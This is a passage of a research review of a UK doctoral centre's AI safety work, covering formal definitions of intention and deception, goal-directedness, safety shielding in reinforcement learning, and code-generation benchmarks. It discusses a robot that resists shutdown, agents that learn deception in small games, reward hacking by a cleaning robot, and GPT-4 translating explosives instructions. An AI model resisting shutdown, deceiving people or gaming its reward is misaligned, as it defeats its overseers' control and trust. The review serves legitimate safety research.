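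A recommender that always shows addictive videos earns 1. Always showing comedies would earn 0.5, because drama lovers would switch off. If drama lovers were certain to watch anyway, the comedies would also earn 1, so under the definition the recommender intends to make drama lovers watch. This result depends on which alternative policy is used for comparison. Matching videos to users' tastes also earns 1, without any outcome being guaranteed, so under the definition there is no intention behind choosing the addictive policy over this helpful one.

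Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if its decision causes that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. An earlier definition, by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, lacked this property. If the user sometimes fell asleep with the app running, and this gave the recommender its best possible result, the earlier definition counted that result as intended, even though the recommender could not cause it. They also prove that an intended outcome must lie on a path of arrows from the decision to a utility. An engineer can therefore use the diagram to rule out some intentions without knowing any of the numbers.

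The definition also covers means to an end. A robot fetching coffee may have to resist anyone who tries to switch it off on the way. Its resistance counts as intended because the robot would not resist if it were sure to stay on. This is a simple example of a common worry in alignment research, that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to avoid being shut down.

Ward and colleagues acknowledge that they define only direct intent, which requires the agent to want the outcome. The definition excludes harm that the agent foresees but that serves no purpose for it. Under this definition, someone who bombs a plane for the insurance on the aircraft does not intend the passengers' deaths, though a court might well disagree. This is a serious omission for safety, because a system that foresees harm and is indifferent to it may be as dangerous as one that seeks it.

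### Testing for intention

Nobody can read an agent's beliefs and utilities directly from a neural network, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version of the definition, in which an agent intends an outcome if it changes its policy once that outcome is certain. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that finds the best policy after every intervention and prefers one policy to another only when the first yields strictly more utility.

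Ward and colleagues first apply the test to CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. Other researchers had trained an agent on it by reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for the results of its actions. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it carried on to the end as before, so it had not intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places did change its route. Strictly, the definition requires checking every combination of outcomes that includes the coin. Ward and colleagues say this is infeasible, and that the simpler test shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself.

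Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. In one exchange, a user who thought they were having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told them to call the emergency services and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. The researchers took this as evidence that GPT-4 intended the user to seek medical help. In another exchange, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It kept hinting when the user said "apple" but stopped when the user said "banana".

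The evidence from CoinRun is stronger than the evidence from GPT-4 because researchers can actually put the coin within reach in the game. Adding a sentence about an ambulance to GPT-4's prompt does not guarantee that one is coming, and the new text may change the model's answer for other reasons.

Ward and colleagues discuss an example that shows the difficulty. A user asks GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it does. When the user makes the same request but adds that they already know how to make C-4, GPT-4 refuses. Since its behaviour changed when the outcome was certain, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives.

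Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the user named it, in which case there was no such intention. Or it may have already made the connection, and the new wording changed how it weighed being helpful against being harmless, in which case there may have been such an intention. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations. A useful control would be a prompt in which the user names C-4 without claiming to know how to make it. If GPT-4 refused that as well, the word alone would probably explain the refusal.

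### Deception

Ward, Toni, Belardinelli and Everitt defined deception in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, published in 2023 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Their definition adapts one from philosophy, in which deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to have a false belief that the deceiver does not hold. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates the definition and applies it to two small games. Henrik Åslund was also a student at the centre.

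Let S be the possible deceiver, T the target and φ (phi) a statement. S deceives T about φ if:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T believes φ, and φ is false.
3. S does not believe φ.

Intention has the meaning given above, and belief is also defined by behaviour. An agent believes φ if it acts as it would after observing that φ was true, and would have acted differently after observing that φ was false.

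Their first example is a war game. S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. S knows which, but T does not. S either defends or retreats, and T sees this before deciding whether to attack. T gains 1 for attacking a weak opponent or leaving a strong one alone. S gains 2 for escaping attack, and 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak.

An honest S defends when strong and retreats when weak. A deceptive S always defends. Suppose T attacks whenever S retreats and never when S defends. The payoffs to S are then as follows.

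| Policy of S | S is strong | S is weak | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 3 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Always defend | 3 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Honest, if T never attacked | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

Always defending is worth slightly more than honesty. T cannot do better either, because nine out of ten opponents who defend really are strong.

Suppose that S is weak and defends. If T were never going to attack, S would do at least as well by being honest (3.0 against 2.9), so S intentionally causes T to hold back. T acts as it would if it had seen that S was strong, and would have attacked if it had seen that S was weak. T therefore believes that S is strong, which is false and which S does not believe. All three conditions hold, so S deceives T.

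The third condition holds because S always defends. Its behaviour does not depend on its type, so on the behavioural definition it has no belief about its type, even though S has observed it. This makes no difference here. But an S that sincerely thought it was strong, and would have defended either way, would also meet the third condition, so an honest mistake could be classed as a lie.

Sahbane and colleagues used the two games to compare ways of preventing deception. With no safeguard, S learned to deceive in both. One safeguard removes the arrow from S's decision to T's decision during training, so that S learns as if it could not influence T. This made S honest in the war game. In the second game, T has to guess a number that only S knows, and S is usually better off if T guesses right. Removing the arrow rules out teaching and persuasion as well as deception, so S had no way to get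 a reward in this game and learned nothing.

The other safeguard, shielding, starts from a policy known to be honest and accepts a better one only if a program confirms that the new policy never meets all three conditions in any setting. Shielding produced the best honest policy in both games.

The result shows that a computer can check the definition, which is an advantage over a definition in words. But the program tries every setting. The war game has two settings and the number game has six, while a game with thirty yes-or-no chance variables would have more than a billion. The experiments also have only one round and fix the target's policy in advance, and Sahbane and colleagues describe them as a proof of concept.

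A language model has no list of settings to work through, and its beliefs are hard to establish. In the war game, anyone can calculate what T would do on learning that S was weak. With a language model, a researcher would have to put that information in the prompt. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that changing the context easily changes a model's beliefs, and that models readily take a described situation as an instruction to play a role. If a model states a falsehood while playing a liar, it is unclear what it believes. The paper also notes that the difference between strategic and reflexive deception depends on the deceiver's beliefs, so this uncertainty affects any claim that a model is scheming.

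Some researchers avoid the problem by leaving the machine's mental states out of the definition. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define deception as regularly leading others to believe falsehoods while pursuing something other than the truth. This refers to the beliefs of the person deceived but does not require the machine to have any. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) cites Ward's work but drops intention from its definition, because the field has not settled whether it is useful to attribute intentions to language models. Its approach comes from research on animals, where the same problem arises.

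Such definitions have practical advantages. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) introduces a measure called belief misalignment, which matched human judgements of deception more closely than four earlier measures. Training models to lower it significantly reduced deception in dialogue. That may be enough for a company that wants its chatbot to mislead fewer customers.

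However, a count of misled customers does not show why the model misled them. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that Park's definition is useful for classifying risks but too coarse to settle whether deception explains the model's choice of behaviour. Experiments that make a model more or less truthful by altering its internal workings do not settle this either, because they show control over true and false answers but not that the model favours a false answer because it misleads someone. Ward's first condition addresses this question directly, so the intention requirement seems worth keeping even though nobody can yet test it reliably on a language model. The distinction matters because better information may stop a model from misleading people by accident but may make a model that misleads them for a purpose better at it.

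### Goal-directedness

Intention concerns particular outcomes. MacDermott's main project on agency asks how far a system's behaviour as a whole looks like the pursuit of a goal. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict what it does. They turn this into a number, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG):

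MEG(π) = max over π′ of E[log π′(d | s) − log(1/n)]

Here π is the agent's actual policy, s is what it observes, d is the action it takes and n is the number of actions available. E is the average over the agent's behaviour. For several decisions, the bracket contains the sum over all of them. The first term measures how well a model policy π′ predicts the agent, and the second measures how well random guessing would do.

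The model policies all pursue a given utility, with different degrees of skill. For each average utility the agent could reach, the model policy is the most random policy that reaches it. An incompetent agent can therefore still count as goal-directed, as long as its mistakes look like those of something pursuing the goal.

Suppose that a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side, and goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The model policy that predicts it best also goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. Using natural logarithms, its average score is

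0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50.

Guessing gets a score of log 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always found the cheese would have an MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and one that moved at random would have an MEG of 0. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also have an MEG of 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

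MacDermott and colleagues prove that rescaling the utility does not change the score, and that the score is zero when the agent cannot affect the utility. When the goal is unknown, their method searches a family of utility functions for the one with the highest score.

They tried both versions in CliffWorld, a grid of 40 squares in which an agent walks to a goal beside a cliff while the wind sometimes blows it off course. When they made the agent more random, both scores fell towards zero. When they instead enlarged the goal from one square to four, the score for the official goal fell, since reaching a large target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. The score for unknown goals stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, and so behaved as if only those squares were its goal.

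Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object to this measure (MEG) and to the wider project. One example is a maze with no cheese, where wandering at random is as good a way to get cheese as any other. They conclude that MEG would count any agent as directed towards anything it cannot influence. This objection fails, because MEG is zero in such cases. They reply in a footnote that zero is then also the highest possible score, which makes all behaviour equally goal-directed. But MEG measures evidence of a goal, and a score of zero means there is no such evidence.

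Their objection about granularity is better. A mouse that goes to the cheese may want this piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. In a maze with one piece of cheese, all of these goals predict the same behaviour, so the score cannot distinguish between them. MacDermott and colleagues largely concede this, writing that the score depends heavily on which variables the researcher chooses. They give the example of a language model and its own text. With a flexible enough family of utility functions, any deterministic policy has the maximum score with respect to its own actions, so learning that the model was "directed" at the words it produced would be uninformative.

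Rajcic and Søgaard infer that goal-directedness cannot be an objective property and only reflects how well a formal model fits a system. That may be too strong, since a researcher could test whether a mouse is seeking cheese in particular by swapping the cheese for other food and seeing what the mouse does. MacDermott and colleagues similarly suggest that a true goal should still predict behaviour after circumstances change, but they leave this to future work.

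MEG also requires running different policies in the agent's environment, and it may be infeasible to compute in large environments. Researchers have therefore used other measures for language models. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates ability from willingness, because a model may fail at a task it could have done. It estimates what a model can do from simpler tests, then measures how fully the model uses those abilities in a larger task. Most of the models tested, which came from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, were not fully goal-directed by this standard.

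*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests of behaviour with probes, classifiers used to find information about the goal in a network's internal activity. The agent coped well when a task changed form but not difficulty, but irrelevant cues that resembled goals affected it. This is a reason to be careful about inferring a goal from a few successes.

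### Agents that forget

Rajcic and Søgaard also criticise MEG for treating the agent as alone in its environment. With two mice, each mouse's best move depends on the other's. A separate tool, the multi-agent influence diagram, represents such cases by giving each agent its own decisions and utilities. The usual theory assumes that agents remember everything they have seen and done. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) shows what happens when they do not.

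Fox and colleagues distinguish two failures of memory. A forgetful agent cannot recall what it observed or chose earlier, while an absent-minded agent cannot recall whether it has already made a choice. In the diagrams they use, extra nodes represent the agents' decision rules, and absent-mindedness appears as a single rule with arrows to two or more decisions.

A known puzzle about a driver shows why this matters. A motorway has two exits. The first is worth 0 to the driver, the second is worth 4, and missing both is worth 1. The exits look alike, and she cannot remember whether she has passed one. If she always exits she gets 0, and if she never exits she gets 1. If she exits with probability p each time, her average payoff is

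4p(1 − p) + (1 − p)².

This is highest at p = 1/3, where it equals 4/3. If the driver instead tossed a coin once before setting out, to choose between always exiting and never exiting, the average could not exceed 1. Randomising afresh at each exit can help an absent-minded agent, but it never helps a forgetful one.

Forgetfulness causes a different problem in games. Suppose Alice and Bob play matching pennies, in which one player wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. Bob must submit his move in advance and confirm it on the day, but he cannot remember what he submitted, and he loses if the two disagree. If he randomises separately each time, he will often contradict himself, but if he does not randomise, Alice can predict him. Fox and colleagues show that this game has no Nash equilibrium if the players randomise separately at each decision. A Nash equilibrium is a pair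 of policies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. There is always an equilibrium if each player may randomise once at the start and commit to the result. For example, Bob could toss a coin beforehand to choose between "heads both times" and "tails both times".

Many learning agents are absent-minded in this sense, because they use the same rule at every step and keep no memory of earlier steps. A team of programs that communicate poorly can also behave like one agent with a poor memory. However, the results are about mathematical games, and Fox and colleagues prove that finding an agent's best policy is intractable in general. It becomes manageable when there are few decisions and the diagram has a simple structure.

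The paper won the best paper award at TARK 2023, a conference on rationality and knowledge. STAI CDT's *Matt MacDermott co-authors paper that wins Best Paper Award at TARK 2023* (2023) presents the award as MacDermott's success, while the University of Oxford's *Oxford Led Team win Best Paper Prize at 19th Conference* describes the team as Oxford-led. Oxford's description is fair, since five of the authors, including the first, James Fox, were at Oxford, and MacDermott was the only one from the centre.

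*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) also uses diagrams with nodes for decision rules to classify decision theories, which differ on how an agent's own choice should affect what it expects to happen. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward extend multi-agent diagrams to agents who have different beliefs about the game and about one another's beliefs. This is relevant to deception because the deceiver and the target usually have different beliefs about the situation.

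### Values, counterfactuals and reward hacking

In the diagrams above, the agent's utility is given. Jazon Szabo, from the first cohort, studies what a machine's objectives should reflect. In his STAI CDT profile, he describes his project as value alignment, and he is looking at how AI agents might reason about values as people do. He presented a paper on values and norms at the European Conference on Multi-Agent Systems in 2020 and contributed another, on combining quantitative and qualitative reasoning, to the same conference in 2022 (STAI CDT).

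A hospital robot could reason about values quantitatively or qualitatively. A quantitative method might give privacy a weight of 3 and speed a weight of 1, so that a large enough gain in speed would justify reading a patient's notes aloud in a corridor. A qualitative rule could rank privacy above speed, however much time the robot would save. People seem to reason in both ways. If either method is defined formally, a program can check whether the robot's decisions follow from the values it was given.

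Jessica Lally presented research on counterfactual reasoning at CLeaR 2025, a conference on causal learning and reasoning. Counterfactual questions concern what would have happened in the same circumstances if someone had acted differently, and ordinary data is often not enough to answer them. Suppose that 60 per cent of patients recover with a drug and 50 per cent without it. The drug might have saved 10 per cent of patients and harmed none, or it might have saved 50 per cent and prevented another 40 per cent from recovering. Both possibilities fit the figures, so the figures cannot establish whether a particular patient recovered because of the drug. Ward's definition of intention is similarly hard to apply outside toy examples, because it compares what would happen under two policies in the same setting.

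Basak Kocaoglu studies reward hacking, in which an AI system earns its reward in a way its designers did not want. Her STAI CDT profile describes work on a logical framework for cases in which several redundant causal paths contribute to such an outcome. The simplest test of causation, removing one thing to see whether the result changes, fails in these cases. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded whenever its camera detects no dirt might both cover the camera and sweep the dirt under a rug. Either trick is enough to earn the reward, so an engineer who tested them one at a time, by uncovering the camera or lifting the rug, would see no change and could wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

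## Experiments on learning agents and language models

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, so a warehouse robot may fall down the stairs several times before it learns to avoid them. Shielding is a way to prevent this. A separate program, the shield, checks each action the agent proposes and substitutes a safer one if the chance of reaching an unsafe state is too high. This kind of shield checks one action at a time while the agent runs, whereas the shield in the deception games approved or rejected whole policies.

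Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues introduced shielding for reinforcement learning in 2018. They computed the shield in advance from a description of the environment, and if that description is right, the agent never enters an unsafe state. But nobody has such a description of a busy street or of most video games. Alexander Goodall, a student at the centre, worked with Francesco Belardinelli of Imperial on a shield that learns its own model of the environment instead. In *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) gave up the strict safety guarantee so that their method could work directly from the pixels on a screen.

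### How the shield works

Someone still has to say which states are unsafe. For a car, the rule might be "no collision, and stop if the light is red". An expert labels the states the agent encounters so that a program can check the rule at every step. The method then has four parts.

1. The agent learns a model of its environment. Goodall and Belardinelli used DreamerV3, an existing system that compresses each screen image into a short code and learns to predict how the code changes after each action. They added a network that predicts a cost, which is 10 when a state breaks the rule and 0 otherwise.
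2. The agent trains two policies inside this model. The task policy pursues reward. The safe policy ignores reward and minimises the cost.
3. Before each real action, the shield simulates 512 futures. Each starts with the proposed action and continues with the task policy for 15 steps. Errors build up in longer simulations, so a further network estimates the cost of what would happen afterwards, which extends the view to 30 steps.
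4. The shield counts the futures that stay safe. If they make up at least 99 per cent, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the agent takes an action from the safe policy.

The threshold is 99 per cent because the tolerated risk of 10 per cent over the next 30 steps is reduced by 9 points to allow for error in the estimate. With 512 futures, the shield allows an action only if at most five are unsafe.

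Looking further ahead matters because danger can become unavoidable before an agent can see it. In Goodall and Belardinelli's example, a robot is near two vats of acid. It can avoid the first by looking two squares ahead, but a conveyor belt leads to the second, and a robot that looks only two squares ahead is already on the belt by the time it sees that vat.

The shield estimates the risk of continuing with the task policy and switches to the safe policy when that risk is too high, without simulating what would happen under the safe policy. Early in training, both the safe policy and the model are poor, and Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that there are few guarantees at this stage.

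### How many simulations an estimate needs

Let μ be the true chance of staying safe. The shield estimates it by the fraction of m simulated futures that stay safe. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the chance that this estimate is wrong by ε or more is at most 2 exp(−2mε²). To keep that chance below δ, it is enough to have

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of at most 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence, ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.05. The formula gives 3.69 / 0.02 = 184.4, so 185 simulations are enough, however complicated the environment is. Raising the confidence to 99 per cent takes 265 simulations, but reducing the error to 0.01 at 95 per cent confidence takes 18,445.

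This calculation assumes that the simulations come from the real environment. For a learned model, Goodall and Belardinelli have a second theorem with a constant four times larger:

m ≥ 2 ln(2/δ) / ε².

The example now needs 738 simulations because half the permitted error is set aside for flaws in the model, and halving the error left for sampling quadruples the number of samples. The theorem also requires that, in every state, the model's probabilities for what comes next be within ε/n of the true ones, where n is the number of steps ahead.

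That condition is too loose by a factor of about two. For example, if the real environment is perfectly safe but the model wrongly gives a 1 in 300 chance of an accident at each step, the condition is met for ε = 0.1 and n = 30. But the model's probability of staying safe over 30 steps is then about 0.905, so its error is about 0.095. That is nearly all of the permitted error of 0.1, and the proof requires the model's share to be at most half. Requiring ε/(2n) fixes the theorem.

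In their experiments, Goodall and Belardinelli set ε to 0.09 and δ to 0.01. Their formula requires 1,309 simulations for these values, but they ran 512. They justify this with a similar but unstated bound on overestimating safety. The choice is reasonable, since an underestimate only makes the shield too cautious. Under the same assumptions, a Chernoff bound, which is tighter for probabilities near 1, requires only about 160.

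An accurate model is much harder to get than enough simulations. With these settings, the guarantee requires the model's error at each step to be no more than 0.003. Another of their theorems gives the amount of experience that would ensure this accuracy in a small world where the agent can count outcomes. On a grid with four actions and four possible next squares, the agent would have to try each action about 14 million times in a square. The agents in the experiments trained for 10 million steps altogether. The theorem covers the worst case, and a neural network can learn about one state from similar ones, so DreamerV3 may do far better than this suggests. But Goodall and Belardinelli did not measure its accuracy, so nobody knows whether the guarantee applied to their agents.

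### Results on Atari games

Goodall and Belardinelli tested the shield on five Atari video games that already had safety labels. In *Enduro*, a racing game, the rule is not to crash. In *Seaquest*, a submarine must not be hit or run out of oxygen, and may surface only with a rescued diver on board. The researchers compared the shielded agent with ordinary DreamerV3 and with a version whose training objective included a penalty for violations. The table gives the total number of violations during training and the best score in any one game.

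| Game | Violations, no shield | Violations, penalty | Violations, shield | Best score, no shield | Best score, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Assault* | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 | 14,738 | 44,467 |
| *DoubleDunk* | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 | 24 | 24 |
| *Enduro* | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 | 2,369 | 2,367 |
| *KungFuMaster* | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 | 97,000 | 117,200 |
| *Seaquest* | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 | 4,860 | 145,550 |

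The shield reduced violations in every game, by 97 per cent in *KungFuMaster* but by only 21 per cent in *Enduro*. Two older agents without a shield, Rainbow and IQN, crashed less often in *Enduro* than the shielded agent, and Goodall and Belardinelli could not explain why.

Safety raised the score in three of the games, probably because being hit or losing energy also ends the game early, so avoiding them improves both safety and score. Goodall and Belardinelli point out that the two will not always go together. For example, a delivery robot that waits for pedestrians will be safer but slower.

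They trained each agent only once on each game. Reinforcement learning can give quite different results from one run to the next, so the smaller differences may be due to chance, though the reduction from 427,476 violations to 10,936 probably is not. They also did not compare their shield with earlier ones, because those were too slow to use during training on these games. Even the best result leaves more than ten thousand violations, which would be unacceptable if each were a real accident.

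Goodall and Belardinelli shielded Atari agents in *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023), a few months before the ECAI paper. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024) extends the method to environments that vary smoothly, as a robot's joint angles do. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), they use Gaussian processes, a statistical method that attaches a measure of uncertainty to each prediction. This is a sensible direction, because the weak point of the 2023 method is that the shield relies on its model equally everywhere. *RECREG* (2026) concerns regular safety properties, which can depend on the order of events. For example, a hospital robot that has handled waste must not enter a ward until it has been through the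 disinfection bay.

### Neighbouring questions for code-writing models

Other students at the centre test language models that write computer programs. Shahin Honarvar presented his benchmark, Turbulence, at the ICST software testing conference in 2025. It detects cases where a model solves one problem but not another that is almost the same. *Turbulence* (Honarvar, van der Wilk and Donaldson, 2023) calls a set of such similar problems a neighbourhood.

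One of their templates asks for a function that adds up the first p positive multiples of a given number. With p = 51, CodeLlama, a model from Meta, wrote correct code on all five attempts. With p = 56, it was wrong on all five. It added up the multiples no larger than 56 instead of the first 56 multiples. Given the number 10, the function should return 15,960, but the model's version returns 150.

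The right answer here changes with the number, unlike in the robustness proofs, where it stayed the same when the input changed slightly. A model that has learned the task should be able to adjust its answer to match.

Honarvar and colleagues wrote 60 templates themselves, so that the models could not have memorised the answers, and asked two experienced programmers to check them. They filled in each template with 100 different values, which made 6,000 questions. They then gave every question to five models five times at each of two temperatures (a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words). This produced 300,000 programs.

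A program counted as correct if it passed a fixed set of tests and also agreed with a reference solution on random inputs.

| Model | Correct at temperature 0 (%) | Correct at default temperature (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 84.8 | 82.2 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 61.7 | 61.3 |
| CodeLlama, 13 billion parameters | 32.7 | 29.3 |
| CodeLlama, 7 billion parameters | 29.0 | 24.8 |
| Command (Cohere) | 5.6 | 6.3 |

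All five models date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones have superseded them. Both CodeLlama models were compressed versions that run on a laptop, so the full models could do better than the table shows. The percentages are now mainly of historical interest, but the method works with any model.

At temperature 0, 4.4 per cent of GPT-4's programs failed only on the random inputs. About one in twenty of those that passed the fixed tests was therefore wrong. In a typical mistake of this kind, a program by GPT-3.5 found the prime factors of every number except 2.

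When a model solved at least 90% of a neighbourhood, the remaining errors often involved a range that started at 0, or whose two ends were equal or next to each other. For example, the correct answer to a question about the items between positions 0 and 1, excluding both, is an empty list. Few people would ask this, but Honarvar and colleagues argue that other software increasingly generates the prompts for language models, and that software does produce such cases.

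Their most interesting category is "consistent failure", where a model solves some of the questions in a neighbourhood but gets at least one wrong all five times. They take this as a sign of a gap in reasoning. GPT-4 failed this way on 21 of the 60 templates at its default temperature, and the larger CodeLlama on 50.

These counts probably exaggerate the number of gaps. If a model has the same 50 per cent chance of solving every question in a neighbourhood, the chance of it failing a given question five times in a row is 1 in 32. With 100 questions, the chance that this happens at least once is 96 per cent, so the template would almost always count as a consistent failure, though the model has no particular gap. At a success rate of 80 per cent, that chance falls to 3 per cent. A consistent failure is therefore good evidence of a gap only in neighbourhoods that the model mostly solves. Honarvar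 and colleagues say that more than five rounds would have given stronger evidence, but they lacked the resources to run them.

### The same question asked five times

Shuyin Ouyang studied how ChatGPT's code varies when the prompt stays the same. In *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the researchers gave GPT-3.5 each of 829 programming problems five times. The problems came from the standard collections CodeContests (165), APPS (500) and HumanEval (164). For each problem, the researchers compared the five programs' text, structure and, most usefully, behaviour when run.

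| | CodeContests | APPS | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of tests passed | 16% | 42% | 63% |
| Problems with no test on which all five programs agreed | 75.8% | 51.0% | 47.6% |
| The same, at temperature 0 | 43.6% | 27.4% | 18.3% |
| Average agreement between two programs | 27% | 47% | 67% |

For 39.6 per cent of the HumanEval problems, one of the five programs passed every test and another failed every test, so a programmer who requested only one program could have received either.

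The second row doesn't support Ouyang and colleagues' inference that most problems led to programs with completely different behaviour. If four programs are identical and correct and the fifth crashes immediately, there is no test on which all five agree, yet six of the ten pairs agree on every test. The last row is a fairer measure. On HumanEval, two programs picked at random gave the same output on two-thirds of the tests.

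The result at temperature 0 is more important. At that setting a model always takes the most likely next word, so the same prompt should give the same program every time, and many researchers had relied on this. Ouyang and colleagues found that OpenAI's service sometimes gave different programs for the same prompt. When they asked for five programs in a single request, the five were almost always identical, so the variation arises between requests. The cause is still disputed. Suggestions include rounding in the hardware and the way some models route work between their parts.

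Lowering the temperature had little effect on accuracy. On CodeContests, the average share of tests passed was 15 per cent at temperature 0 and 16 per cent at the default of 1. Telling the model to reason step by step before writing code raised the share to 19 per cent at temperature 0, but made the programs less consistent.

GPT-4 was more consistent than GPT-3.5 at the default temperature. On CodeContests, all five of GPT-4's programs disagreed on every test for 46 per cent of problems, compared with 76 per cent for GPT-3.5. Ouyang and colleagues call this a slight improvement, which understates it. At temperature 0, the two models hardly differed. The versions they tested have since been superseded.

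The researchers also examined 76 papers on code generation and found that only 21 per cent took this randomness into account. A benchmark score from a single run may therefore depend as much on luck as on the model. Turbulence largely avoids this problem by using five rounds for each question.

Ouyang says he started his doctorate in October 2023, two months after the study first appeared, so the centre's training cannot have prompted it. A later version of the study includes a GPT-3.5 model released in January 2024. According to STAI CDT's *From Code Generation to Knowledge-Enhanced Program Repair* (2025), the study has more than 300 citations.

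### Code that relies on other code

Ouyang has since turned to data science, where programmers usually call functions from shared libraries rather than write statistical methods from scratch. A language model can call the wrong function, use the wrong settings or invent a function that does not exist.

His program DSrepair, presented at the ICSE software engineering conference in 2025, repairs such code using a knowledge graph, a symbolic record of facts and the links between them. When a program fails, DSrepair looks up the relevant library functions in the graph and gives the language model this information along with details of the bug. According to the STAI CDT account, DSrepair significantly outperformed five other methods in tests with four language models. It is one of the clearer examples of the centre's original idea applied to language models, because the graph supplies explicit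 knowledge that the model lacks.

*DSCodeBench* (2025) describes a benchmark that Ouyang and his co-authors built to measure the problem. It has 1,000 tasks taken from code on GitHub, a public site where programmers share code. The tasks cover ten Python libraries, and their solutions average 22.5 lines. The paper reports results for ten language models. Real code makes the tasks more realistic than those in Turbulence, but it also means that some models may have been trained on the solutions.

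The benchmark took nine months to develop, and the team revised it several times because early versions were too easy for newer models. In STAI CDT's *Helping AI Write Better Code* (2026), Ouyang adds that some weaknesses persisted from one generation of models to the next. If that holds up, the findings about those weaknesses will stay relevant longer than any model's score.

### What tests and proofs can each establish

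Ouyang's experiment found that a language model can be nondeterministic at temperature 0, even though its mathematical description is provably deterministic. The experiment could detect this because it ran the actual service, including the underlying hardware and software. Nobody could have predicted from Goodall and Belardinelli's theorems that shielding would help so much in *KungFuMaster* and so little in *Enduro*. Experiments can also uncover failures that nobody had thought to specify, such as CodeLlama's trouble with 56.

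Tests, on the other hand, cover only a sample. Suppose a model answered all 6,000 Turbulence questions correctly. If the questions were independent random samples, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 2,000, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, a tool that writes thousands of programs a day would produce several faulty ones daily. A proof covers ordinary cases and those chosen to make the model fail, but the estimate would apply only to questions of the same sort as those in the test.

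Proof and experiment can also be combined. Nobody can yet prove that a language model writes correct code, but it is sometimes possible to prove that a particular program it wrote is correct. Honarvar and colleagues mention earlier researchers who did this for programs written by GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Hoeffding's inequality, a proven result that applies to experiments, bounds the error from running too few simulations, but not the error from simulating the world inaccurately.

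### Students' topics in 2019 and 2024–25

None of the eleven students STAI CDT lists from 2019 mentions language models in their profile summary, but several already worked on neural networks. Besides Henriksen's proofs, there were Sophia Kalanovska's project to find logical rules that represent what a network does and Joseph Pober's project to combine neural and symbolic methods. Åslund wanted to use verification to tell safe ways of exploring from unsafe ones, which is close to the problem Goodall later took up.

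Four of the twelve students STAI CDT lists for 2024–25 mention language models or mechanistic interpretability, the study of a neural network's internal computation. An interpretability researcher might look for the internal signal that makes a chatbot refuse a request, then suppress it to see whether the refusals stop. Nathalie Kirch works on both language models and mechanistic interpretability. Israel Mason-Williams uses mechanistic interpretability to study neural networks more generally. Mingrui Ye applies language models to marking and teaching, and Katharine Sparks combines them with programs that reason over knowledge graphs. A broader count would include Christos Ziakas, who works on large generative models.

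Symbolic methods are still common among the twelve. Omar Adalat uses temporal logic, a language for statements about what happens over time, to shield learning agents. Ma'ayan Armony uses structured common-sense knowledge to make robots' plans safer, and Kocaoglu's logic of reward hacking is also symbolic. The change is therefore smaller than one might expect from the rise of chatbots, and some of it was inevitable because ChatGPT appeared only in 2022.

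The students wrote the profiles themselves, often describing what they hope to do, and a project can change a lot in four years. Some of the recent students are affiliated. Gerrit Quaremba belongs to a separate UKRI project on auditing AI for harm, and STAI CDT also describes Mason-Williams as affiliated. There may be many more, since the centre offered only affiliated places for October 2024. Affiliated students' topics partly reflect what other funders wanted to pay for.

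## Studies of explanation, fairness and the people affected

Several of the centre's students study the people who use AI systems or are subject to their decisions. Some run surveys and interviews, and others build computer simulations of borrowers or social media users. This work belongs to the responsible research strand, which all students also cover in their ethics training.

### When people want a robot to explain itself

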